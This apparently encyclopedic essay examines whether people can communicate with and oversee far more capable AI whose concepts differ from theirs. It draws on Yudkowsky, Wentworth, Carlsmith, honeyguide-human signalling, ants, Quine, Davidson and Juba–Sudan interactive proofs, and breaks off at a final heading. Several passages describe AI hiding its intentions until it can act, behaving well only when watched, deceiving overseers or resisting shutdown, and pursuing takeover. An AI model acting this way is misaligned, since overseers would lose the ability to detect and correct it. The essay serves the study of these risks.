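# Communicating with and overseeing far more capable AI without a shared ontology

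## The question, the terms and the two positions

Communicating with and overseeing AI without a shared ontology is a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The problem would arise if a system far more capable than the people who build and use it worked with concepts they lack. They might then be unable to tell it what they want, check what it produces, or use its results safely. Researchers disagree about whether very capable systems will have such concepts, and about how much would go wrong if they did. They have argued mostly from thought experiments, with some evidence from real models.

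### Terms

In this debate, an ontology is the set of concepts a mind or a model uses to divide up and describe the world. In *Professional Vision* (1994), the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin gave the example of a farmer and an archaeologist who see different things in the same patch of dirt. The farmer sees soil that will support some crops and not others. The archaeologist sees features, the profession's term for traces of past human activity such as the dark stain of a rotted post. Archaeologists learn to pick out, map and classify features through shared practice, which Goodwin studied at field schools and described in *A Linguistic Anthropologist's Interest in Archaeological Practice* (2006). Neither the farmer nor the archaeologist is wrong about the dirt. Theirs is an easy case because they share a language, a kind of body and nearly all their other concepts.

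A translation is a mapping that recovers a concept of one ontology from the concepts of another. The archaeologist translates when she explains a post stain to the farmer in terms of wood, rot and colour. One mind can also hold several ontologies at once. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk site, illustrates this with a chess player who sees a slab of wood as a board, with pawns and legal moves, but still knows what wood is.

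The overseer is the person or weaker AI system that checks a stronger AI system, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between them. Oversight requires both enough understanding of what a system does to catch harmful behaviour and enough power over the system to correct it. Verification means establishing that an answer is correct, as opposed to producing it.

A capability gap can exist without a difference of ontology, and vice versa. The farmer and the archaeologist have different concepts but no particular gap in capability. Someone very fast at mental arithmetic outdoes most people at long division, but may use only what those people also learned at school. The hard case for oversight is a system that is far more capable than its overseers and also has its own concepts.

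### Conveying, checking and using

The general worry contains three questions. Can people and the AI convey meaning to each other? Can people check the AI's answers? Can someone safely use a result without understanding it?

An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows why it helps to keep them apart. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined showing people of the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they do not know. Showing them the design therefore fails to convey its meaning, but they could check that the machine cools a room by standing in front of it. They could not judge whether it is safe to run for ten years, because none of them could work out what happens if the coolant leaks. Yudkowsky used the example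 to argue that people understand their own minds about as poorly as people in the thirteenth century understood heat, so a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could defeat them with a strategy that would make no sense to them even while they watched it.

### Yudkowsky on alien thought

*AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 33, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The item makes two claims. The first is that such a model is opaque, a mass of numbers nobody can read. The second is that the thoughts behind the numbers would very likely not translate into human thinking even if somebody could read them, so better instruments would help only with the first problem.

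In item 32, just before it, Yudkowsky argues that words trace only an outer surface layer of human thought, and that the machinery underneath never gets into any dataset. He concludes that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system purely by having it imitate human words. He allows one exception, a system strong enough to contain some inner intelligence that works out what the humans are doing, but such a system would be modelling people from outside and no longer thinking the way they do.

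Items 28 to 30 bear on checking and do not depend on alien concepts at all. A more capable system searches options that people never consider, and its outputs pass through a world too complicated for people to trace the consequences. Yudkowsky concluded that no single AI output could be powerful enough to save the world and also simple enough for people to check first. All of this could hold for a system that shared every human concept. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is much more hopeful, on the ground that checking is usually far easier than producing.)

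Item 33 gives few reasons for its claim, and the Chicago essay supplies some of the missing ones. There may be many ways to divide reality into concepts, so that the human way reflects human needs and human brains. More useful concepts than ours may exist, and a system under pressure to predict well would tend to find them. Or the true structure of the world may be very unlike the human picture of it, so that a better model would seem stranger to us.

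In June 2024 Yudkowsky gave a more graded view, in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He now expected some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He expected the least in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example was "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI with nothing like effort might have no such notion. It might instead sort problems by how readily they can be solved by each of seven different methods. He allowed that some mapping might still exist, because the idea is so general.

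This matters because Yudkowsky thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown), the two things people most want to put into an AI, are both heavily reflective. Another participant in the thread supported the claim about values, arguing that much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free of pain, and that most people want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe needs hardly any such self-reference. The boundary between reflective and non-reflective concepts is less clear than it looks, however. When one reader offered "marriage" as a non-reflective concept, another replied that a priest and a registrar can disagree about whether a couple was ever married, depending on how much weight each gives to church and state.

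A commenter also compared the statements of 2022 and 2024 and found the contrast stark. Yudkowsky did not call it a change of mind, but he described the 2022 list as something of a rant, so the later comment is probably the better guide to what he thinks. On physics, however, the forecast in the Chicago essay is nearly the opposite of the one in that comment. According to the essay, everyday concepts such as dogs and tables are likely to survive and theoretical ones are likely to become alien, since people have replaced their fundamental physics since ancient Greece but kept their idea of a dog. Neither forecast is backed by a measurement, and both can be right if an advanced system keeps something that corresponds to "electron" inside a theory that no physicist would recognise.

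### Wentworth's conditional argument

Wentworth's post was an attempt to find the one belief that, if he changed it, would turn his outlook into Yudkowsky's. His best guess was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads most minds to settle on much the same concepts. Wentworth expects it to hold and took Yudkowsky to reject it. He then worked out what would follow if it failed badly:

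1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals with superhuman skill. People will have practically no bargaining power over these systems, except so far as the systems' aims already suit them.
2. The systems have alien ontologies. To keep the argument short, suppose that no faithful and robust translation of human concepts into the system's own exists, perhaps because it would be too long to fit inside the system.
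3. Nobody can then give the system human values in full.
4. Instruction following fails as well, because the meaning of the instruction has no faithful counterpart inside the system.
5. Corrigibility fails, unless it happens to be so natural a concept that even a very alien mind can represent it.
6. A system that cared about keeping "humans" around would care about its own version of that concept, and would happily replace people with something cheaper that fitted it.
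7. Interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a network's internal representations mean and do, finds at best weak correlations that break down in new situations. More mature methods would not cure this.
8. Systems grow more alien as they grow more powerful. Sooner or later one of them acts on the world with enough force for the mismatch to matter, and people die.

Wentworth added that the systems would understand all this and have reason to hide their long-term intentions until they could act. He found a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He gave a probability of "maybe about 10-20%" to Yudkowsky being basically right about the concepts, and called this nontrivial but not his median expectation.

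The failures in steps 3 to 7 do not follow from one another. Each hangs directly on step 2, and Wentworth himself marked step 2 as the oversimplified one. What he would actually expect in a pessimistic world is that a translation exists but is very long, so that developers would need very high precision to instil it. That is a weaker premise, and it yields a weaker conclusion: the technical hopes become hard rather than impossible. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation and all the hopes are open again. (Wentworth's later work with David Lorell includes a theorem on when such a translation must exist.)

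The argument also conflates two directions of translation. People need their own concepts to have counterparts inside a system to instruct it, and they need its concepts to have counterparts in theirs to read its reasoning. One can succeed without the other. The Chicago essay describes a modern physicist who turns up in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and cannot explain how any of it works. That physicist could presumably still learn the local word for "lamp" and light one on request. Steps 3 and 4 would not apply to a system in the physicist's position, but much of step 7 would still hold.

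Wentworth's own research programme needs some success in both directions. In *The Plan* (2025), he aims to make interpretability reliable, look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would serve as a good target, and then redirect the system's search for plans toward it. This requires that the AI has such a concept and that people can recognise it.

### The objection from human text

The optimistic position starts from how developers make these systems. A large language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which it probably could not do well without modelling what people mean. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that current systems must grasp human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their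 development. He contrasts this with evolution, a comparison Yudkowsky often uses. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because no human had that concept until recently, whereas an AI developer starts with a system that already has the relevant concepts.

Carlsmith also points out that interpretability researchers often find representations inside models that people can recognise. He concedes that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects. Researchers are more likely to report the patterns they can make sense of.

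An AI may learn a representation of human values along with its other concepts. A commenter under Wentworth's post compared predicting people to predicting the mistakes students will make on a mathematics problem, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answer. People spend a lot of time trying, and failing, to say what they value, so a system that predicts them well should end up with some representation of what they are trying to say. This partly answers item 32, because even if words show only the surface of human thought, a good enough predictor can predict better by modelling what lies under it. But Yudkowsky's exception already allows for that, and his point that such a system models people without thinking like them still stands.

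In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, David Jilk (2017) concluded that an AI would need something that functions much like the human capacity for concepts and language in order to improve itself without human help. People store their knowledge in words, diagrams and tools, all of which have to be interpreted. To use the speed of light in a new setting, for example, a system must know that sunlight, lightning and reflections are all light, recognise the instruments that measure its speed, and distinguish physics from the many poems that also mention light. If programmers entered the number by hand, the same difficulty would arise with the next concept. A system without this capacity would have to rebuild a large part of human science through its own experiments before it could design its successor.

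In a comment on Wentworth's post, Jilk turned this into a dilemma. If an AI cannot understand what people want, it cannot understand what they have discovered either, and it would take decades or perhaps centuries to become dangerous. If it understands some human concepts, it can build on them until it understands both human science and human values.

Jilk claimed only that an AI needs human-like concepts to make use of human knowledge, not to operate in the world, and he said that his conclusions don't guarantee anything good for people. Within those limits his argument seems right, and it weakens the extreme form of step 2, since a system that learned chemistry from textbooks has some working translation of "carbon". The dilemma applies much less to a system that learns all of human science and then develops its own concepts, because people might be unable to understand that system even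 if it understood them perfectly well.

### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A pessimist can accept most of this and still deny that it helps. Wentworth argued that position in the comments as a devil's advocate. A hypothetical AI might model the entire world as quantum fields. Its model would contain people, in the sense that it would contain all their particles, and would predict them very well. But the AI would not use the concept of a person in its reasoning, so an instruction in its terms would have to be specified at the level of fields. No one expects a real system to work like this, because the computation would be impossible. The example only shows that predicting people very well does not strictly require thinking with their concepts.

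A reader replied that such a system could surely do the translating itself, much as a physicist can answer a school mechanics question without using relativity. Wentworth answered that it wouldn't need to translate, because it could work out which sounds from its loudspeaker would lead a human examiner to award the mark, and make those sounds. From outside, those answers would look the same as translated ones.

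The difference would show up if, for example, people asked the system to run a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. The reader thought the system could easily predict what people would count as "the company" or as "accepting". Another commenter agreed, but only while a real person is there to give the verdict, because the system then has something real to predict. Once nobody is there, or the situation is too complex for anyone to judge, "accept" has to refer to something inside the system, namely whatever stand-in happened to match people's verdicts during training. That stand-in may not match their verdicts anywhere else.

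This reply succeeds, but it shifts the problem from conveying meaning to training. The system in the example knows what people mean, but training rewards outputs, and several different internal proxies can produce the same outputs. That could happen even in a system whose concepts were entirely human, just as a person can know exactly what honesty is and still lie. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2024 comment. He doubted that machine learning could reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even where a short mapping exists, and guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth replied that he shared the doubt and did not base his hopes on that kind of training.

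Carlsmith accepts that knowing a concept is different from caring about it, and claims only that having human concepts so early makes them likelier to shape the system's motives. His evidence is that when current models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a truly strange goal, but he still finds it quite plausible that the models' underlying motives are alien. He hopes that safe instruction following can tolerate some strangeness, just as image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they can be fooled by doctored pictures that would not fool a person. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives.

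The comparison with image classifiers is the weakest part of his case, because a classifier does not choose when it fails. Item 31 of *AGI Ruin* is about a system that could, since it chooses its visible behaviour to mislead the people watching. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about such a system. As the commenter on the company example noted, experimenters cannot set up a test without being present in it themselves.

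## Honeyguides, ants and chimpanzees: communication between unequal species

Other animals offer some evidence on whether minds with few concepts in common can convey meaning to each other. The best-studied case is the greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax. Honeyguides know where wild bees nest but can rarely get at the wax, because the nests are in tree hollows and the bees sting. People can smoke out the bees and chop the nests open, but have trouble finding them. So a wild honeyguide, with no training, chatters at a person and flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The person follows, takes the honey and leaves wax behind.

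### The honey-hunters' call

Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt ("brrr-hm") when they want to find a honeyguide and while they follow one. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested whether the birds respond specifically to this call or to any sign that a person is near. Spottiswoode went on 72 walks of 15 minutes with two Yao hunters and a loudspeaker (BBC News, *Wild birds 'come when called' to help hunt honey*). On 24 walks the speaker played the hunters' call. On another 24 it played a hunter shouting ordinary words, such as "honey" or his own name, which would attract a bird that was just looking for people. On the rest it played the sound of a ring-necked dove, as a control for animal sounds.

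The biologist Jerry Coyne summarized the results in *Honeyguides and humans* (2016), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. A honeyguide offered to guide on 66.7% of walks with the call, 25% with the human words and 33.3% with the dove. The party found a nest on 54.2% of walks with the call (about 13 walks) and 16.7% with either control (about 4). The experiment was small, but the effect was large. The loudness of the recordings did not affect the outcome.

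This left open whether the birds are born preferring that sound. Spottiswoode and Wood largely answered this question in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023). Hadza honey-hunters in Tanzania use a melodic whistle instead of the Yao's trill and grunt. The researchers played both calls in both countries, with a man calling his own name as the control.

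| Sound played | Walks with a guide, Tanzania (Hadza area) | Walks with a guide, Mozambique (Yao area) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Man calling his name | 26.1% | 50% |

A foreign call worked no better than a shouted name. An inborn preference for these sounds should have made both calls work in both places. The researchers also measured how quickly each recording faded and found that local calls did not carry further through local bush. They concluded that honeyguides learn the call of the people around them, though they had not tested whether the birds learn it from one another. The urge to guide, however, seems to be innate. Young honeyguides try to lead people within weeks of leaving the nest, and they cannot have learned this from their parents, who lay their eggs in the nests of other species.

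The calls also vary over much shorter distances. In January 2026 a team led by the ecologist Jessica van der Wal published recordings of 131 hunters from 13 villages in the same Mozambican reserve. According to the University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026), the calls differed more the further apart the villages were, and habitat acoustics did not explain the pattern. Hunters who move to another village take up its call. Van der Wal told Mongabay in *honeyguide birds learn local human dialects* (2026) that they do this out of self-interest, because the local call probably gets the most honey. That headline goes a little beyond the evidence. The team recorded people, and inferred that the birds are probably learning the dialects too because the partnership works across the whole reserve.

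### Why the exchange works

The call is an arbitrary sound that has meaning only because both species gain by treating it the same way. Spottiswoode and Wood modelled this as a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other. They estimated that a hunter in Hadza country who used the local whistle would find about 2.8 nests an hour, against 1.2 for one who used the Yao call. A bird that ignored the local call would miss people who were ready to open a nest for it.

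The two species need very little in common to cooperate this way. The bird has to tell a person who is looking for honey from one who isn't, and the person has to tell a guiding bird from other birds. Within minutes, the person sees whether there is a nest and the bird sees whether there is wax. (Formal results on communication between computers also require that each side can sense whether it is getting closer to its goal.) In the 2016 study, about three in four guided trips ended at a nest, so following a bird was worth a hunter's time.

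*To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) describes four trips in 2018, out of 108, on which a honeyguide led people to something other than bees: a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago, a small primate. The birds flew and called much as they do on the way to a nest, so the hunters could not tell the difference in advance. The Yao take such trips as a friendly warning of danger, while some other peoples take them as punishment for failing to leave the bird wax. The researchers found no support for either explanation and thought the bird had most likely misremembered what was at that spot, though four cases cannot establish much. People can evidently be wrong about why a honeyguide behaves as it does and still get honey with its help, because they can easily see when it has led them to a snake instead.

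The bird has a harder time checking on the people. In some honey-hunting cultures, Lloyd‐Jones and colleagues report, hunters pretend not to notice a nest, or leave it unopened, so that the bird stays hungry and shows them more. Birds in these places still guide people. Brian Wood, the anthropologist who ran the Tanzanian trials, told WNYC in *How Wild Birds Team Up With Humans To Guide Them To Honey* that the relationship involves both mutualism and manipulation. A honeyguide can tell that it got no wax, but it cannot tell that the hunter saw the nest and pretended not to. People would be in the bird's position with a far more capable AI. They could communicate well enough to cooperate and could check whether they got what they expected, but they could not detect that the AI was deceiving them about the arrangement.

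### Trading with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that this reply misunderstands the ants, which could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue to cracks that hands can't reach. A colony of meat ants strips a small carcass at around 70 grams a day, which is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour, whereas by Grace's rough estimate a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and would work for $5.

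Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle would be absent. Grace also answers the objection that an AI's concepts might be too far beyond human ones for any bargain. She says trade doesn't require the full range of the more capable party's concepts, and that telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot. Honeyguides support this point, since they cooperate with people using one call and without sharing human concepts such as market value.

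Grace argues that people would gain almost nothing by simply taking what ants have. Killing a colony yields some dirt and a few crumbs, whereas its value lies in work that only living, willing ants can do.

This is right about ants, but it depends on our losing almost nothing by leaving them alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky used horses to make the opposite case. The economic theorem of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist regardless. A horse needs hay and land, and once these are worth more than its work, its owner gains more by sending it to slaughter. By the same logic, nothing guarantees that people could produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could.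 Horses are also evidence against Grace's emphasis on communication, since drivers could tell them what to do quite well and this did not save them when engines arrived.

A shared language can also help the stronger side to coerce. Grace's example of a simple bargain, "leave or die", is a threat. In the discussion under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one participant noted that if people could do something more cheaply than a superintelligence, it could probably force them to do it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the general point that trade benefits a weaker party that is already protected against seizure, but otherwise gives it no extra security. Honeyguides have a natural form of this protection, because a hunter cannot force a bird to reveal where a nest is, and he loses little by leaving it the wax.

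Grace concedes that AI systems will probably do everything better than people at some point, but she doubts this must happen as soon as they become powerful. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while. Her argument makes it plausible that people and AI could strike deals during that period, but it gives much less reason to think people could oversee AI. For example, ants that cleaned a cafeteria in exchange for sugar could check the sugar, but they could not find out that the owner planned to demolish the building.

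### Serving ants on their own terms

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, removed the conflict of interest altogether. He imagined people who sincerely serve ants, and who do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. (What people would consider good for ants is a different matter, and he excluded it.) He set aside how such an arrangement could come about, and wrote short fictional memoirs by the servants to see whether any version of it would satisfy the ants. The memoirs differ mainly in how much freedom the people have:

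- In the first, people do only tasks that ants understand. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when ants begin to die in large numbers they carry on with their chores.
- In the second, they are free to act as they like and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and release them next to the colonies, so that there are always more to kill. The ants could neither foresee this nor understand it if somebody explained.
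- Elsewhere people may study the world but may only inform the ants, as in proposals for an AI that answers questions and never acts. They manage to convey where food and predators are. They cannot convey what an infection is, and the colonies die.
- In another version they may act on their own theories, but only through actions the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but a fungicide is off limits, and many colonies collapse.
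- In the sixth memoir the ant hill is sacred and everything else is open to change. People fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to protecting ants on Earth, and no ant ever travels to another planet, because that would mean altering the hill.
- In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

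As overseers, the ants lose most of what their servants could do for them, including the cure for the fungus, if they permit only what they recognise. But if they permit more, they can't tell a fungicide from an anteater farm. Judging results doesn't help either, because each anteater killed beside the nest looks like good service. A honeyguide doesn't have this problem because the only result it needs to judge is a piece of wax.

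The council in the last memoir tries to fill the gap by interpretation, but Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from relativity, since an ant that understood it would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up on interpretation and maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own theory of what is good for them. The outcome in the sixth memoir seems less bad than he makes it sound, at least for the ants. They stay safe in the hills they know and lose a future they never imagined. He allows that people might settle for something similar.

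How far this applies to people depends on whether an AI could be as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that it could not, because people might come to understand anything important given enough time and help. He sees no grounds for confidence in that, and cites quantum physics, which people still find deeply unintuitive after a century. But the example also counts against him, because physicists who lack an intuitive picture of quantum mechanics can still calculate with it, test its predictions and build devices that use it. An ant can do nothing comparable with a fungicide. People, unlike the ants in the memoirs, can also ask whether a plan they don't understand will kill them, though they may not be able to trust the answer.

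### Chimpanzees and the second species

Chimpanzees are a closer comparison than ants because they resemble people far more. In the opening essay of a series on "otherness" and control, Carlsmith argues that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls this the second species argument and shortens it to "chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." People and chimpanzees can read some of each other's gestures and moods, and people have taught a few chimpanzees to use signs. But this communication gives chimpanzees no control over the fate of their forests, which depends on human decisions about farming, logging and conservation that they cannot follow.

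Carlsmith calls the argument very far from airtight, partly because "we get to build the aliens". Chimpanzees did not design, train or test humans, but AI developers choose what a system learns from, can test it in thousands of situations before they release it, and can alter or delete it if they dislike what they see.

This difference helps communication, because AI systems learn from human writing. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand people extremely well, perhaps better than people understand themselves. But while chimpanzees can easily tell that humans are not chimpanzees, people may find it harder to see how AI systems differ from humans. Carlsmith expects training to make the systems seem human, and warns that they may have reasons to appear more human than they are.

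Because developers build the system, they can correct it while it is still too weak to resist or to fool their tests. What they learn then is useful later only if the system does not change in important ways as it becomes more capable.

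## A field linguist and two computers with no common language

Honey-hunters and honeyguides need only one call because they want only one thing from each other. People overseeing a capable AI would have to understand much more. Philosophers have asked whether any amount of evidence could settle what a complete stranger means, and computer scientists whether a user could get correct answers from the stranger without first settling that question.

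### The rabbit and its rivals

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

She can test the guess by saying "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether people agree, though she first has to guess which of their responses means yes. Suppose they agree whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. She then knows when people use the word, but translations other than "rabbit" predict the same answers. "Gavagai" could mean an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its owner. It could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points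 at a rabbit also points at a part, a stage and a piece of that larger object.

The linguist could next point at a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Speakers should say yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But to ask this she needs their word for "same", which she also had to guess. If the phrase she translates as "is the same as" means "belongs to the same animal as", they will say yes even if gavagai means "rabbit part". She can keep a wrong translation of one word if she adjusts her translations of others to fit.

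Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that contradict each other even though both fit everything the speakers say or would say in any situation. He also thought there was no further fact about which manual is right. On his view, reading a speaker's brain would not settle the question, and presumably reading the numbers in a neural network would not either.

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, objected in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that combinations of words narrow the choice of translations. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", people should accept "white gavagai" when a brown rabbit shows a white tail. If they refuse, the word more likely means a whole rabbit. A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but every change like this makes the translation manual longer and odder. Quine expected a sensible linguist to choose "rabbit",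 because short words usually stand for whole things that move against a background. This is safe to assume about other people, but less so about a mind with a very different body or no body.

Quine's rival translations agree in every possible situation, so hardly any practical decision in oversight depends on choosing between them. A guard told that there is an undetached part of a bomb in the basement will clear the building as fast as one told that there is a bomb. The danger comes from translations that have agreed in every situation so far but diverge in a new one, like the stand-in for "accept" that matches people's verdicts only while people are there to give them. More evidence can distinguish such translations, if the overseer gets it in time.

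### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody could have reason to believe that a completely untranslatable language exists. (A conceptual scheme is roughly an ontology.) To treat a creature's noises as speech, an observer has to think that the creature is asserting things or asking for them. That means crediting it with fairly specific beliefs and desires, which the observer can discover only by interpreting the noises. So any evidence that the creature has a language also helps to translate it.

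Davidson considered whether people could learn of an untranslatable language secondhand. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people can't understand Plutonian themselves. Davidson replied that if a Saturnian appeared to say "I am translating Plutonian", people should wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian correctly. The same doubt would arise for a chain of AI systems in which each system explains the thoughts of a slightly more capable one to a slightly less capable one.

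Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation. Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands.) Either he has misjudged the mast's position, or he uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. His friend chooses whichever reading makes him more reasonable overall. Davidson thought all interpretation works this way, by assuming the speaker is mostly right about the world. If so, there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

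The usual objection is that this method fills the speaker with the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. It works between people, who all get hungry and all see boats. If the speaker wants nothing that people want, or notices things they can't, then the most reasonable reading by human standards may simply be wrong. The argument also seems to make human ability the measure of what counts as a language. A chimpanzee that cannot interpret a lecture on tax law has no reason to think it is language, and it is language all the same. (Other philosophers have argued directly over whether there could be thoughts that people can never have.)

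Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion does little to reassure overseers. It concerns what people have reason to call a language, and an AI's internal representations could steer its actions whether or not they count as one. The blurred line between concepts and opinions does not help much in practice either. If an AI calls a reactor "safe" and the reactor then explodes, the harm is the same whether the AI meant something unusual by the word or was mistaken about the reactor.

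### From meaning to goals

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language intended for extraterrestrials to learn from radio signals alone. To teach "equals", the sender transmits one pulse, a new signal and one pulse, then five pulses, the signal and five pulses, and so on through many examples. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, objected that Freudenthal never stated his assumptions precisely enough to prove that this works. In particular, he did not show how many examples are enough, and he assumed the receiver would connect the signal with the intended concept.

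Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan, computer scientists then at MIT, dropped the requirement that the two sides mean the same thing. In their example, which is much like Quine's, one speaker has swapped "left" and "right", "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise", and every other such pair. Unless something outside the conversation reveals the swap, both sides will find the conversation entirely sensible. Juba and Sudan counted such cases as successes. They asked what the user wants from the conversation and whether it can get that without a common language. A conference version of the work followed as *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008).

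In their main case, the user is a computer with limited time that needs yes-or-no answers to problems too hard for it to solve. The server can solve them, but the two computers share no language, so the user needs an interpreter, a program that translates its questions into the server's language and the replies back. The user can list all possible programs in order, so the right interpreter is somewhere on the list.

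The user has difficulty knowing when it has found the right interpreter, because a wrong one also turns the server's replies into yes and no. A visitor to Bulgaria may similarly take a nod for yes when it means no. The user cannot check the answers by solving the problems itself, since it went to the server for help with problems it couldn't solve.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof avoids this problem. It is a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier that a claim is true, and in which even the most capable prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. For example, suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or not, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ,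 she can always answer correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

Similar proofs exist for hard calculations. Suppose a prover claims that a formula in ten variables, each either 0 or 1, adds up to 600 over all 1,024 combinations. The verifier doesn't want to add up 1,024 terms, so the two proceed in steps:

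1. The verifier asks for the sum over the last nine variables only, written as a polynomial in the first. The values of this polynomial at 0 and at 1 must add up to 600.
2. The verifier picks a random number from a very large range, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the value that the polynomial takes there.
3. They do the same with the second variable, then the third, until random numbers have replaced all ten.
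4. The verifier works out the formula once, for those ten numbers, and compares the result with the prover's last value.

If the true total is not 600, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the wrong one almost certainly differs from the right one at the random number. The prover then has another false value to defend in the next round. In the last step the verifier computes the value itself and finds the error.

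Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed methods of this kind, and Adi Shamir extended them to every problem in a class called PSPACE. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the player to move can force a win at Hex, a board game, on a board of any size. (AI researchers later modelled debate between two AI systems on such proofs.)

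### How the user finds an interpreter

Juba and Sudan's user takes the verifier's part. It goes through the list of possible interpreters and does the following with each:

1. It guesses an answer to its problem, say "yes", and starts an interactive proof that the answer is yes.
2. Whenever it needs the prover's next move, it turns the question of what a perfect prover would do into another problem of the same kind, and puts that problem to the server through the interpreter.
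3. It repeats the proof several times. If most of the attempts succeed, it accepts the answer and stops.
4. If they fail, it tries the opposite answer, and then goes on to the next interpreter.

The second step works because the user's problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that any other problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a case of it. The server can therefore take part in a proof just by answering problems of the kind it can solve. Since a bad interpreter might run forever, the user gives each one a time limit and retries it later with longer limits. The user also runs a very slow brute-force program alongside the interpreters, so the user eventually stops even if the server never helps.

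A wrong interpreter produces nonsense, and the proof fails. This wastes time but almost never leads to a wrong answer, because the proof protects the user against any prover, including a garbled one. The resulting theorem is that, for every PSPACE-complete problem, a single user strategy gets correct answers from every helpful server, in a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

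A server is "helpful", in the exact sense used here, if some efficient user could reliably get correct answers from it, whatever anyone had said to it before. The last condition matters because the user will send a lot of nonsense while it tries interpreters. A server that locks users out after three bad messages is not helpful in this sense. The definition also excludes a server that can solve the problem but secretly flips a coin before each reply and reverses its answer on heads, because no one can use its answers without seeing the coin.

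### What happens without a check

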